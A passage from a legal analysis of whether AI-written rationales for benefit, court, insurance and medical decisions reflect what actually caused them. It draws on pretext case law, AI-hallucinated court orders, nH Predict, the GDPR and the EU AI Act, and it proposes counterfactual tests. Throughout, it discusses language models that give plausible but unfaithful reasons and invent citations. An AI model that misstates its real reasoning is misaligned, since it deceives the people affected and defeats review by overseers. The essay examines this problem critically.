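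The census case also involved officials who knowingly searched for a reason, but the official who signed the woman's letter believed it, and nobody set out to deceive her. It is unclear whether a court would call a reason contrived if no person contrived it. The purpose of the rule suggests that a court should, since the majority wanted agencies to give genuine justifications that courts and the public can examine, and an untrue reason is not a genuine justification even if the official who gives it is honest.

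The vote was 5–4, according to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Commerce v. New York*. Dissenting from this part of the ruling, Justice Thomas argued that courts should presume officials act properly, partly out of respect for officers who swear to support the Constitution. That argument doesn't apply to software. Thomas also feared endless accusations of pretext, although he thought the record would almost never show that a stated reason had played no part. Such evidence might be much easier to produce for an AI system, which would help claimants but could also make endless accusations more likely.

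*Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) established a procedure for detecting pretext in jury selection. Each side in a US trial can remove some potential jurors without giving a reason. In *Batson*, the prosecutor removed all four Black potential jurors this way, and an all-white jury convicted a Black defendant. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids removing jurors because of their race. To challenge a removal, a defendant must first point to facts that suggest discrimination. The prosecutor must then give a reason unrelated to race, and the judge decides whether it is genuine.

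In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), the Court held that the prosecutor's reason doesn't have to be persuasive or even plausible at the second stage, so the defendant's protection depends on the judge's decision at the third. A language model can nearly always supply a neutral reason, and usually a plausible one. A judge who relied on how convincing the reason sounded would miss the pretext.

### What evidence exists for a model

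Lawyers have exposed pretext with several kinds of evidence, and some of it has no good equivalent for an AI system.

| Evidence | How it exposed a pretext | What exists for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Internal papers | In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), prosecutors' notes marked the names of Black candidates for the jury | Prompts, logs and saved chains of thought, which may not mention the factor that mattered |
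| Testimony | The Commerce policy director described looking for a rationale | Developers can describe the design, but asking the model only produces another rationale |
| Timing | The Secretary pursued the census question before the Voting Rights Act reason appeared | Logs show when the model wrote its reasons; a probe may detect an earlier answer, but can mislead |
| Comparison of like cases | In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), prosecutors removed Black candidates for views that they accepted in white ones | Testers can rerun the same file with one fact changed |

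Comparison works better for a model than for people. No two potential jurors are alike, so a prosecutor can always point to some difference between them, but a tester can give a model two files that differ only in the name of the clinic.

Suppose the system refuses the woman's claim in 19 of 20 runs with the file unchanged. When the tester substitutes another clinic's name, it refuses her in only 4 of 20, which is strong evidence that the clinic mattered. When the tester keeps the clinic's name but deletes the finding about sitting, it still refuses her in 18 of 20. This suggests that the stated reason had little effect, although other medical evidence in the file might have taken its place.

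To run this test, the woman needs access to the same version of the system with the same settings. Courts usually review only the agency's record, and they allow inquiry into the decision-maker's mental processes only after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. If a court applied that rule to software, she might need the test results to get the access she needs to run the test.

The challengers in the census case got past this obstacle partly because the Secretary filed an extra memo disclosing that he had been considering the question for some time. The government later agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material to the record. Even then, the Supreme Court held that the trial judge had ordered further evidence too early. An official who doesn't know about the shortcut can't disclose it in a memo. A court could avoid this problem by treating the system's logs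 and test results as part of the record the agency must produce.

### Secret reasons and untrue ones

The best-known US cases about algorithms and due process concern reasons that a company kept secret. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The sentencing judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the COMPAS assessment. The company wouldn't reveal how COMPAS weighed its factors, and Loomis argued that this violated due process.

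The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Bradley (2016) reasoned that Loomis could see the scores, argue that they were wrong and check the 21 listed questions and answers about his history, one of which gave his number of earlier arrests as twelve. This doesn't fully answer his objection, because he can't learn how much weight the program gave to his arrests by checking the number.

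The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. The scores must not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Reports containing them must warn judges that:

- the company keeps its method secret
- nobody had completed a study to validate the tool for Wisconsin's population
- some studies had raised concerns that it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
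- the tool needs constant monitoring and adjustment

In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Abrahamson joined the majority but added that judges who consider risk assessment tools must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record.

The sentencing judge later said that he had used the scores only to corroborate his other findings and would have imposed the same sentence without them. Nobody can test this by having him decide the case afresh without the scores, but a tester could remove the scores from a model's input and see whether its recommendation changed.

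*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, was more favourable to the people affected. Houston's schools rated teachers partly on how much their pupils' test scores had grown compared with the state average. The software company SAS calculated these ratings with a secret program. Earlier court decisions required the district to tell a teacher the cause of a dismissal in enough detail for the teacher to show any error.

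The district did not check the teachers' ratings, and it conceded that teachers could not reproduce them. The teachers' own expert could not reproduce them either, despite having much more access to the code. The U.S. District Court found that this evidence amply supported the teachers' due process claim of unfair procedure and refused to dismiss it before trial.

The two sides settled without a trial, as Loewus (2017) reported that October in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the agreement bars dismissals based on these scores while a teacher can't independently test or challenge them. The ruling doesn't conflict directly with *Loomis*, because the Texas court described COMPAS as a factor that had not determined the sentence, whereas it found evidence that Houston had dismissed teachers because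 of their scores.

Loomis and the teachers at least knew that they were missing information. Suppose a language model had replaced COMPAS and explained its high-risk rating by citing Loomis's twelve arrests and repeated returns to custody. He would have checked both facts, found them correct and had no secrecy to complain about, even if the rating had actually depended on his neighbourhood. Similarly, a detailed but untrue explanation of a teacher's dismissal would seem to meet the Houston standard, but it would not serve the standard's purpose of letting teachers show errors. A teacher who corrected an error in the stated reason would still lose the job, because the dismissal was based on something else.

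Disclosing the code would help less with a language model than with a conventional scoring program. An expert might be able to work out from the code how a scoring program weighs arrests or test results, but nobody can simply read a language model's reasons that way. For a language model, the right to test the system, as in the Houston settlement, would be more useful than the right to see the code.

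### Justification or cause?

The strongest objection to demanding the real reasons is that a legal decision needs a good justification, whatever caused it. In *The Judicial Decision* (1961), the philosopher Richard Wasserstrom distinguished how a judge arrives at a conclusion (discovery) from how the judge shows that it is right (justification). A judge may begin with a hunch and then find that the law supports it, just as a mathematician may guess a theorem before proving it, which doesn't make the proof any worse. On this view, the woman has no complaint if the evidence and the law support refusing her.

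Some established rules fit this view. The Supreme Court noted in *Chenery* that an appeals court must uphold a lower court's correct result even if the judge gave the wrong reason, because sending the case back would waste time. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) adds that courts regularly uphold federal statutes on grounds that Congress did not state. Juries usually give no reasons for their verdicts.

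*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) similarly argues that a legal search system should trace each rule to the official acts that make it valid. This would help a reader check whether the cited law was in force, but it would not show whether the law had influenced the decision.

The objection succeeds when the law allows only one answer and a reviewer can check it. If a claimant missed a strict deadline by a month, the refusal is correct whatever the model relied on. The objection also succeeds if an official studies the file independently and refuses the claim for the stated reason, because the reason is then the official's own. But an agency shouldn't assume the official did this just because they signed the letter. In the medical trials described earlier, explanations often made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

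The objection is much weaker when the evidence supports more than one answer. Suppose one doctor reports that the woman can sit for six hours and another says twenty minutes. An official could reasonably believe either, so the agency could justify refusing her or paying her. Neither justification shows why the agency chose as it did. *Chenery* treats agencies differently from lower courts partly for this reason. If Congress has left a judgement to an agency, a court can't make that judgement in its place, so the agency must actually have made it. A letter describing a careful comparison of the two doctors' reports doesn't meet that requirement if the agency never compared them.

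The objection also fails when the complaint is about unequal treatment. Suppose a man from another clinic has the same medical evidence and receives the benefit. Each decision may look justified on its own, and the unfairness appears only when someone compares them and asks what caused the difference. *Batson* is an even clearer example, because a prosecutor can lawfully remove a juror for almost any reason. Judges therefore can't test the removal by asking whether it was well justified. It is unlawful if race caused it. The census ruling also depended on cause, since the majority rejected an explanation that would otherwise have been good enough.

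Even so, the woman might lose a claim of racial discrimination. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids intentional discrimination, and a worse outcome for Black claimants doesn't by itself prove intent. Nobody at the agency set out to exclude them by using the clinic's name. She would probably have a better chance arguing that the name has no bearing on her disability and that the decision did not rest on the evidence. If she won, the court would most likely send the case back to the agency, as the Supreme Court did in *Chenery* and the census case. The agency could still refuse her, but the specialist's report could change the result if the agency had to decide without the clinic's name.

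## What has happened when courts, agencies and insurers relied on machine-made reasons?

US appeals courts have thrown out several rulings that contained invented facts or cases, most of which came from AI tools. They have disciplined a lawyer, taken a case away from a judge and ordered new rulings, but they have rarely established what produced the original decision. So far, there are more allegations than findings against agencies and insurers.

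### A restraining order with invented facts

In April 2025, Mississippi passed a law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. Teachers, students, parents and activists sued, arguing that the law violated their right to free speech. On July 20, federal judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, which briefly blocks a law while the court considers the case.

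The order named eleven plaintiffs and two defendants who were not in the complaint, according to extracts from the later appeal ruling quoted in PJ Media's *October's Dishonorable Judicial Conduct Award Goes to a DEI Judge* (2026), a hostile opinion column. It relied on declarations from four people who did not exist or had never taken part in the case. It also misquoted the law, to which it attributed the closure of programmes at three colleges, though the programmes were apparently invented.

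The state's lawyers asked about the errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order the next day, backdated the new version to July 20 and removed the original from the public docket. The replacement still cited a nonexistent 1974 appeal decision, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, pointed this out within days.

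The state then asked Wingate to restore the original order to the record and explain what had gone wrong, but he refused. The ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations* reports that he called the errors clerical and said the correction did not affect the substance of his ruling. In August 2025, he issued a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting block on the law. The injunction incorporated the replacement order by reference, including the nonexistent case.

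A law professor told News From The States that lawyers can't demand an explanation from a judge who makes such mistakes, though judges can demand one from lawyers. When a senator asked for one in this case, Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from information on the docket, and that an early draft had gone out without the usual checks. He said that by "clerical" he had meant that nobody had confirmed certain information, not that the core legal reasoning or the result was wrong.

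The state appealed the injunction. At the hearing in August 2026, one appeal judge asked whether the court could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision (Brewer, 2026, *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*). The plaintiffs' lawyer accepted that the errors were serious but said AI had not told Wingate to grant the order (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*).

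On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, vacated the injunction and ordered the case reassigned to a different judge. Judge Jerry Smith's opinion in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* criticised the legal analysis as well as the inventions. In extracts printed in Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026), Smith wrote that Wingate had accepted the plaintiffs' claims while barely considering the state's arguments. Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the opinion's last paragraph (Hot Air, *Most Epic Benchslap Ever*, 2026), so the detailed criticism comes from two of the three judges. The plaintiffs had several weeks after the ruling to ask for a rehearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026).

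### What the "clerical" defence concedes

Wingate said the invented material did not affect his reasoning. If that is true, some of the reasons he published were not his reasons for the decision; otherwise, he blocked a state law partly because of events that never happened. Mississippi's lawyers could have spent weeks proving that no college had closed a programme, and then learned that the supposed closures had not affected the decision.

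A judge who thought the law unconstitutional as written might have blocked it whatever had happened at three colleges. The legal argument would then have decided the case, the facts wouldn't have mattered, and the order's rationale would be partly faithful. But facts usually matter to a restraining order, because the people asking for it must show that they are likely to suffer harm that a later ruling couldn't repair. Programmes that had already closed would have been good evidence of such harm.

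Wingate in effect ran a removal test on his own decision when he took out most of the invented facts, and the result stayed the same. As with the medical models, the remaining grounds may simply have been enough to support the result. But a judge, unlike a model in a controlled test, may also want to defend a result he has already announced.

The Fifth Circuit took that last possibility seriously, reasoning that after such an embarrassment a judge would be tempted to prove his first view right and would find it hard to set aside. It also objected that Wingate had never explained why the order should stand without the false material. Such an explanation would have had to identify the grounds that did support the order, which the state needed to attack.

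The court did not establish his motive. Smith wrote that the judge, or perhaps "its AI agent", had manipulated the law "apparently to satisfy a policy agenda". This is close to an accusation of pretext, but Smith inferred it from the poor quality of the legal analysis, and a judge can also reason badly in good faith.

The clerk's instructions to Perplexity would be better evidence. If the clerk asked for an order granting the plaintiffs' request, someone had already decided the result, and the tool's text was a post hoc rationalisation. If the clerk asked whether the request should succeed, the tool may have influenced the result, contrary to what the plaintiffs' lawyer told the court. Wingate didn't include the instructions in his letter or say when he decided to grant the order.

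### Orders drafted by one side's lawyer

American trial judges sometimes ask a lawyer for one side to draft an order, which the judge then signs. In *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, three Black former employees of a Georgia school district sued it for race discrimination. The trial judge refused to dismiss their cases, signing an order that their lawyer had drafted. On June 10, 2026, the Georgia Court of Appeals found that the order ignored binding Georgia precedent, misquoted cases and relied on at least one case that an AI tool had invented. The court called it "troubling" that the lawyer had submitted such an order and "regrettable" that the judge had noticed none of the errors (Berman, 2026, *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*).

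The appeals court reversed parts of the ruling and sent the federal discrimination claims back for the judge to reconsider under the proper legal standards, according to CBS News' *Georgia appeals court warns against AI-generated fake legal citations*. The invented case may have been the ruling's least important fault, because a ruling that ignores binding precedent can be wrong even if every case it cites is real.

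A month earlier, the Georgia Supreme Court had dealt with a more serious example, involving Hannah Payne, who was serving life in prison for murder and had asked for a new trial. The prosecutor used AI to draft both the brief opposing her request and the order denying it, and did not check the citations. The court's opinion, *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (published on FindLaw), lists nine of the order's citations for which the case did not exist or did not support the point, and identifies two more in footnotes.

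The prosecutor apologised but said that withdrawing the citations did not affect "the correctness of the trial court's ruling", as quoted in Law360's *Ga. Prosecutor Suspended Over AI Errors In Murder Case*. This defence is much like Wingate's but weaker, because the prosecutor was vouching for a judge's reasoning, and only the judge could know why he or she had refused the new trial.

These orders come closer than *Fitch* to showing post hoc rationalisation. A prosecutor drafting an order that refuses a new trial already knows the conclusion, so the AI tool was used to find support for it. The judge might still have read the draft, weighed its reasons and agreed with them, which would have made them the judge's own. But the nonexistent cases stayed in, so whoever checked the draft did not check those citations.

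An invented case can be the real reason for a decision. Suppose a draft order describes a fictitious precedent that forbids a new trial in the circumstances at hand, and the judge believes it and refuses a new trial because of it. The stated reason is false, but it is faithful because it is what persuaded the judge. This is one reason an invented citation does not prove that a rationale is unfaithful.

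The Georgia Supreme Court suspended the prosecutor from practising before it for six months, vacated the order and told the trial court to issue a new one without fictitious or misattributed citations. The judge could still refuse the new trial, just as the SEC reached the same result again after *Chenery*. But the Supreme Court also barred either side's lawyers from writing the new order. This helps Payne more than the corrected citations do, because the judge now has to work out the trial court's own reasons.

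The losing side can sometimes find these errors easily. In an earlier Georgia case between a husband and wife, the wife argued that an order apparently drafted by her husband's lawyer was void because it relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's side responded with 11 more citations that were invented or irrelevant, including an invented one to support a request for legal fees, according to Akron Legal News (2025). The appeals court vacated the order and suspected that someone had used AI, but could not establish it.

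### Chatbots in judges' own offices

A state judge in Oklahoma told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and that an order he drafted cited two cases that do not exist, according to the law firm Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). In New Jersey, federal judge Julien Neals withdrew an opinion that contained fake quotations and misstated the outcomes of cases. He said that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and that an early draft had gone out by mistake, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*.

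Research and drafting raise different problems. A judge who asks a chatbot what the law is before deciding may decide wrongly because the answer is wrong, though his written reasons could still faithfully report what he believed. If he has already decided and asks the chatbot for supporting arguments, the decision may be sound, but the arguments did not produce it. The two fictitious citations in Oklahoma do not show which of these happened.

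In January 2023, Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, ruled that a health insurer had to cover an autistic child's treatment without charging the family fees. He asked ChatGPT questions about the case and included its answers in his judgment. Colombia's Constitutional Court found no violation of due process in its 2024 judgment T-323, because Padilla had reached and justified his decision before he used the chatbot.

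The Colombian court therefore accepted a defence similar to the one that failed in *Fitch*. The difference is that Padilla had disclosed ChatGPT's answers and given other reasons that a higher court could review. If those reasons were sufficient to support the result, ChatGPT's answers were unnecessary. But a judgment that includes text the judge didn't rely on can still mislead the parties about what they need to disprove.

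A Dutch case from the same year shows the opposite use. A court in Gelderland had to value the loss to a homeowner whose neighbour's building work had shaded his solar panels. The judge used ChatGPT to help estimate how long the panels would last and what electricity cost, and said so in the judgment. Lawyers criticised the source, but the homeowner knew these estimates affected the award and could challenge them with better ones.

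### Agencies that use AI to prepare decisions

Government agencies have begun to use language models to help prepare decisions. In 2024, Nevada's employment department arranged for Google to supply a system that would read transcripts of unemployment-benefit appeals and recommend a ruling to a human referee, who would make the final decision. This resembles the invented disability case, except that a hearing has already taken place. Drafting a ruling from the transcript requires a referee to look for evidence on both sides, but a referee who starts from a recommendation may look only for evidence that supports it.

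Britain's Home Office has tested a tool that summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. Its 2025 evaluation reported that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript, and the researchers removed these from the trial. A tool like this can distort a decision even if it writes none of the reasons. If a summary leaves out a threat that the applicant described, the official may refuse the claim for lack of evidence and honestly give that as the reason. The applicant could find this error by comparing the refusal with the transcript, if they have a copy and know to look.

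In both examples, a machine prepares the material and an official is responsible for the result. An agency could therefore give an untrue reason, though neither example is evidence that one has.

### Medical coverage

The best-known dispute over coverage concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need nursing-home care after leaving hospital. It compares the patient with earlier ones and is not a language model. In November 2023, the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, in federal court in Minnesota (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*).

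The lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict's estimates to cut off payment for care that patients' own doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. It describes nH Predict as a guide to the care a patient may need, and says its coverage decisions follow Medicare's rules and the terms of the patient's plan.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but allowed two contract claims to continue. The insurer's documents had told members that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. At this stage, a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach, so Tunheim did not find that nH Predict had decided anyone's coverage.

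If the allegations are true, the refusals are a clear example of unfaithful reasons. Suppose a letter says that a patient no longer needs daily nursing, but the insurer actually stopped paying because the program had predicted a 17-day stay and the 17 days were over. The doctor could prove that the patient still needs daily nursing without learning about the prediction. This could happen without a language model, since a person or a standard template could supply the medical reason.

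The complaint also alleges that patients won more than 90% of their appeals, a figure that news reports have often called the program's error rate. It puts the share of patients who appeal at about 0.2%, which would mean 200 appeals and about 180 successes out of 100,000 refusals. These results don't show whether most of the other 99,800 refusals were right. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but many patients with strong cases are too ill to do so. A successful appeal also shows only that the refusal was wrong, since the insurer may have sincerely misjudged how much care the patient needed.

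UnitedHealth's internal records could provide more evidence. If refusals clustered on the predicted last day, including for patients whose condition hadn't changed, the prediction probably influenced those decisions. If reviewers often approved care well beyond that day, the company's account would be more credible.

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, began a trial of AI-assisted review in six states in January 2026. In the trial, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), private companies use AI to help check whether selected treatments, such as certain operations for knee arthritis, meet Medicare's rules. Only a licensed clinician may decide that a treatment doesn't qualify. The companies receive a share of what Medicare saves on care it considers wasteful.

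Critics object that this payment rewards refusals. That incentive is a reason for suspicion, but it isn't evidence of how any decision was made, and doctors who earn a fee for each operation have the opposite incentive. The requirement for a clinician protects patients only if the clinician's judgement is independent. Medicare could test this by giving clinicians some of the same files with the AI's recommendation reversed. If their decisions and medical reasons usually reversed too, the recommendation would be strongly influencing both.

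### Why invented reasons come to light

A reader can expose an invented case by searching for its name. The press had reported by the end of July 2025, before Wingate issued the injunction, that *Cousins* did not exist. Even so, the appeal judges did not discover the problem until the hearing 13 months later, according to the Fifth Circuit's opinion.

Suppose instead that Wingate's order had cited a real 1974 decision about free speech in schools, quoted it correctly and applied it sensibly, but that the decision had played no part in the result. The order would have passed every check that exposed *Cousins*, as well as Wingate's new office procedure, under which staff print every cited case and attach it to the final draft. A swap test like that of Sadhu and colleagues can't be run on a judge, though it might expose the problem in an AI system.

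The known cases are therefore a biased sample. The French researcher Damien Charlotin has recorded more than 1,600 incidents of AI hallucinations in courts and arbitration, most of them in filings by lawyers and other litigants. CBS News cites his count as a measure of the problem, but it includes only invented content that somebody noticed. Better models and automatic citation checks could bring the number of new incidents close to zero without making AI rationales any more faithful.

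The invented citations prove that review failed. If a judge signs an order citing 20 cases and nobody has noticed that two of them don't exist, then probably nobody read the other 18 for that order either. If those 18 are all real and relevant, an appeal court would have no reason to ask whether any of them had influenced the decision.

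## Would an unfaithful rationale satisfy the legal duties to explain?

An unfaithful rationale would breach the clearest duty to explain, which comes from EU data protection law, but its recipient would often be unable to tell. The other duties are vaguer, and the EU has postponed many of its new rules on AI. None of the duties expressly requires anyone to test whether the stated reasons produced the decision.

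| Duty | Who must explain, and to whom | In force in December 2026? | Would an unfaithful rationale comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation using personal data, to the person affected | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The developer, to the organisation using the system | No, it starts in December 2027 or August 2028 | Unclear |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system, to the person affected | On paper since August 2026, but perhaps with little effect | Probably not |
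| US exemption for decision-support software | The developer, to the clinician, as a condition of avoiding device regulation | Yes | Probably not |

### The EU right to meaningful information

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the main ruling on what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The firm told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit.

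The explanation therefore supported the opposite of the actual decision. The Vienna court handling the case asked the EU Court whether information is meaningful only if the person can check that the decision was based on it. The Vienna court reasoned that otherwise companies could give incorrect information and the right would be useless.

The EU Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Reasons that played no part in the decision can't meet that standard, however convincing they are. The firm could not use the complexity of its system as an excuse. It also could not just send her a formula or a description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which an organisation could find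 out with a counterfactual test.

The ruling is less useful for detecting a false explanation. CK noticed the problem because the score contradicted the refusal. Suppose she had moved house twice in a year, and the firm had instead given that as the reason, saying that frequent movers tend to miss payments. She would have had no reason to doubt it. The Vienna court's expert had proposed giving her the formula, the value assigned to each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation against them.

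The EU Court did not adopt that proposal. It held that a company that objects to disclosure because of trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its general rule denying requests that would reveal trade secrets. An authority could therefore test the explanation on CK's behalf, though the ruling doesn't oblige it to.

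The right mainly concerns decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. A score can count as a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. By the same reasoning, the right might still apply when a doctor signs whatever the software recommends. It probably would not apply when a radiologist reads the X-ray herself and then agrees with the software, even if the software's explanation swayed her. A separate EU directive governs personal data in criminal justice, so the defendant in the invented bail case could not rely on this right.

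### The EU AI Act

The main duties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Some are products, such as many medical devices, that already need safety checks under the laws listed in Annex I. The rest are systems for uses listed in Annex III, which include public benefits, policing and the courts.

Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). The systems must come with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" (RGPD, *Article 13*).

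The word "correct" applies to the instructions, not to each rationale the system writes. A developer might try to comply by warning in the instructions that the rationales may not reflect how the system reached its answers. That would be honest, but a radiologist would still not know which rationales to trust. If the instructions presented the rationales as the system's real reasons and tests showed otherwise, the instructions would be incorrect.

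Article 13 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed it in July 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The European Parliament and Council said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep buying an unchanged diagnostic system that first went on sale in July 2028, even if the system did not comply with Article 13.

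Article 86 gives people affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for an explanation if the decision was based on the output of an Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also covers decisions that are not solely automated. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

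It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Most of the AI Act became applicable on 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. A claimant could still argue that Annex III already lists the relevant uses.

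The exemption for older systems is a bigger obstacle. It exempts operators of high-risk systems, including deployers, from the whole Act except its bans. Read literally, it applies to every Annex III system in use in December 2026, since all of them reached the market before the classification rules start. On that reading, Article 86 will have little effect before December 2027, and unchanged older systems may stay exempt for longer.

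Article 86 also leaves out most diagnosis. The EU's medical device laws are in Annex I, so a patient misdiagnosed by an X-ray system would normally have no right to an explanation under this article. The health uses in Annex III, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, include deciding who is eligible for public healthcare, setting prices for health insurance and prioritising emergency calls. A medical device that also had one of these uses could fall under both annexes. The list does not clearly cover a private insurer's decision to stop paying for a patient's nursing home, because that decision concerns neither public benefits nor pricing.

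Small differences in what a system does can determine whether it is high-risk. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk classifies a system that decides who is eligible for preventive screening as high-risk, but not one that only identifies people who need preventive care, provided that its output doesn't affect who gets access. Article 86 more clearly covers courts, because the examples in the Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* include systems that draft judgments.

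An unfaithful rationale can easily be clear, but it may not be meaningful. The EU Court's reading of "meaningful" in CK's case suggests that the explanation must describe what actually happened. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively, which false ones do not.

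But the deployer, who has to give the explanation, may know only what the system wrote. Suppose an AI tool drafts a ruling that evicts a tenant and cites two missed payments, and the judge reviews and signs it. The court could honestly tell the tenant that a tool wrote the draft and that the missed payments were the main element. If the draft had really depended on her nationality, neither she nor the judge would find out.

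### The US exemption for decision-support software

US law gives patients no similar general right. Instead, it makes explanation part of the test for whether medical software needs oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, decision-support software does not count as a device if it meets four criteria:

- it does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings
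- it works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional
- it is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, rather than rely mainly on them

The FDA's latest guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), is not legally binding. Under it, the hypothetical pneumonia system would be a device however good its explanations were, because it reads X-rays. A language model that reads a written case history might be exempt. The model that diagnosed a blood clot in the lung would probably still be a device, because the FDA considers that doctors making urgent decisions have too little time to review the basis for a recommendation. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*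 (2026) that the FDA has not made clear which decisions are time-critical.

The FDA normally expects software exempt from its device rules to offer options rather than a single answer. But it does not intend to enforce those rules against software that gives one recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include a diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values when the alternatives are highly improbable. If the software itself judged them improbable, the doctor has even more need to know why.

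The FDA does not discuss whether a rationale written by a language model counts as the basis for a recommendation. A rationale alone would not be enough, because the agency also recommends telling clinicians what information the software uses, how the developer built and tested it, and whether any of the patient's data are missing. In one example, the FDA considers software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram to be a device, partly because the doctor can't learn which key variables influenced the recommendation. A doctor can't learn this from an unfaithful rationale either, but may think they have.

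A developer could reply that "the basis" means the grounds a doctor can assess, whatever caused the output. In another FDA example, software matches a patient with kidney failure to treatment options in published guidelines. The doctor can open the guidelines, check the match and reach an independent view. If a language model cites the right guideline and the right facts, the doctor can do the same even if the model used neither to produce its answer. Like the earlier argument from justification, this reply works only when the guideline settles the question, not when it allows several treatments. The kidney software also actually applies the guidelines it shows, so its justification is the cause of its output.

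A product can also easily appear to satisfy the rule without doing so. The rule depends on what the software is intended to do, and the developer is the first to judge whether its product is exempt. The FDA suggests that some developers may need usability tests. If such a test checked only whether clinicians could follow the explanation, a fluent but false rationale would do well.

### Who answers when a doctor relied on the explanation?

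Suppose a language model reads a patient's record and diagnoses heart failure, citing his swollen legs and breathlessness. He has both symptoms, but the model based its diagnosis on his referral from a heart clinic. He actually has kidney failure. The doctor accepts the diagnosis, and the delay in treating his kidneys harms him.

In the United States, a claim against the doctor would usually depend on whether a reasonably careful doctor would have done the same. If a careful doctor would have ordered a kidney test, a convincing rationale is no defence. But if the rationale would have persuaded a careful doctor too, the patient may lose, so a more plausible rationale weakens his case against the doctor.

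The patient could sue the developer instead, but he would have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The developer would probably answer that its software only advised and that the doctor made the decision. The FDA exemption supports this answer, since it is based on the assumption that the doctor will not rely mainly on the software. The patient's best reply is that the developer promised a basis the doctor could review but supplied an unfaithful rationale.

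To prove this, he could have an expert rerun the system on his record with a different referring clinic and see whether the diagnosis changed. He would also have to show that a faithful rationale would have made a difference. It probably would have, because few doctors would accept a referral from a heart clinic as proof of heart failure. The hospital might share responsibility if it bought the system without checking it or pressed staff to follow it.

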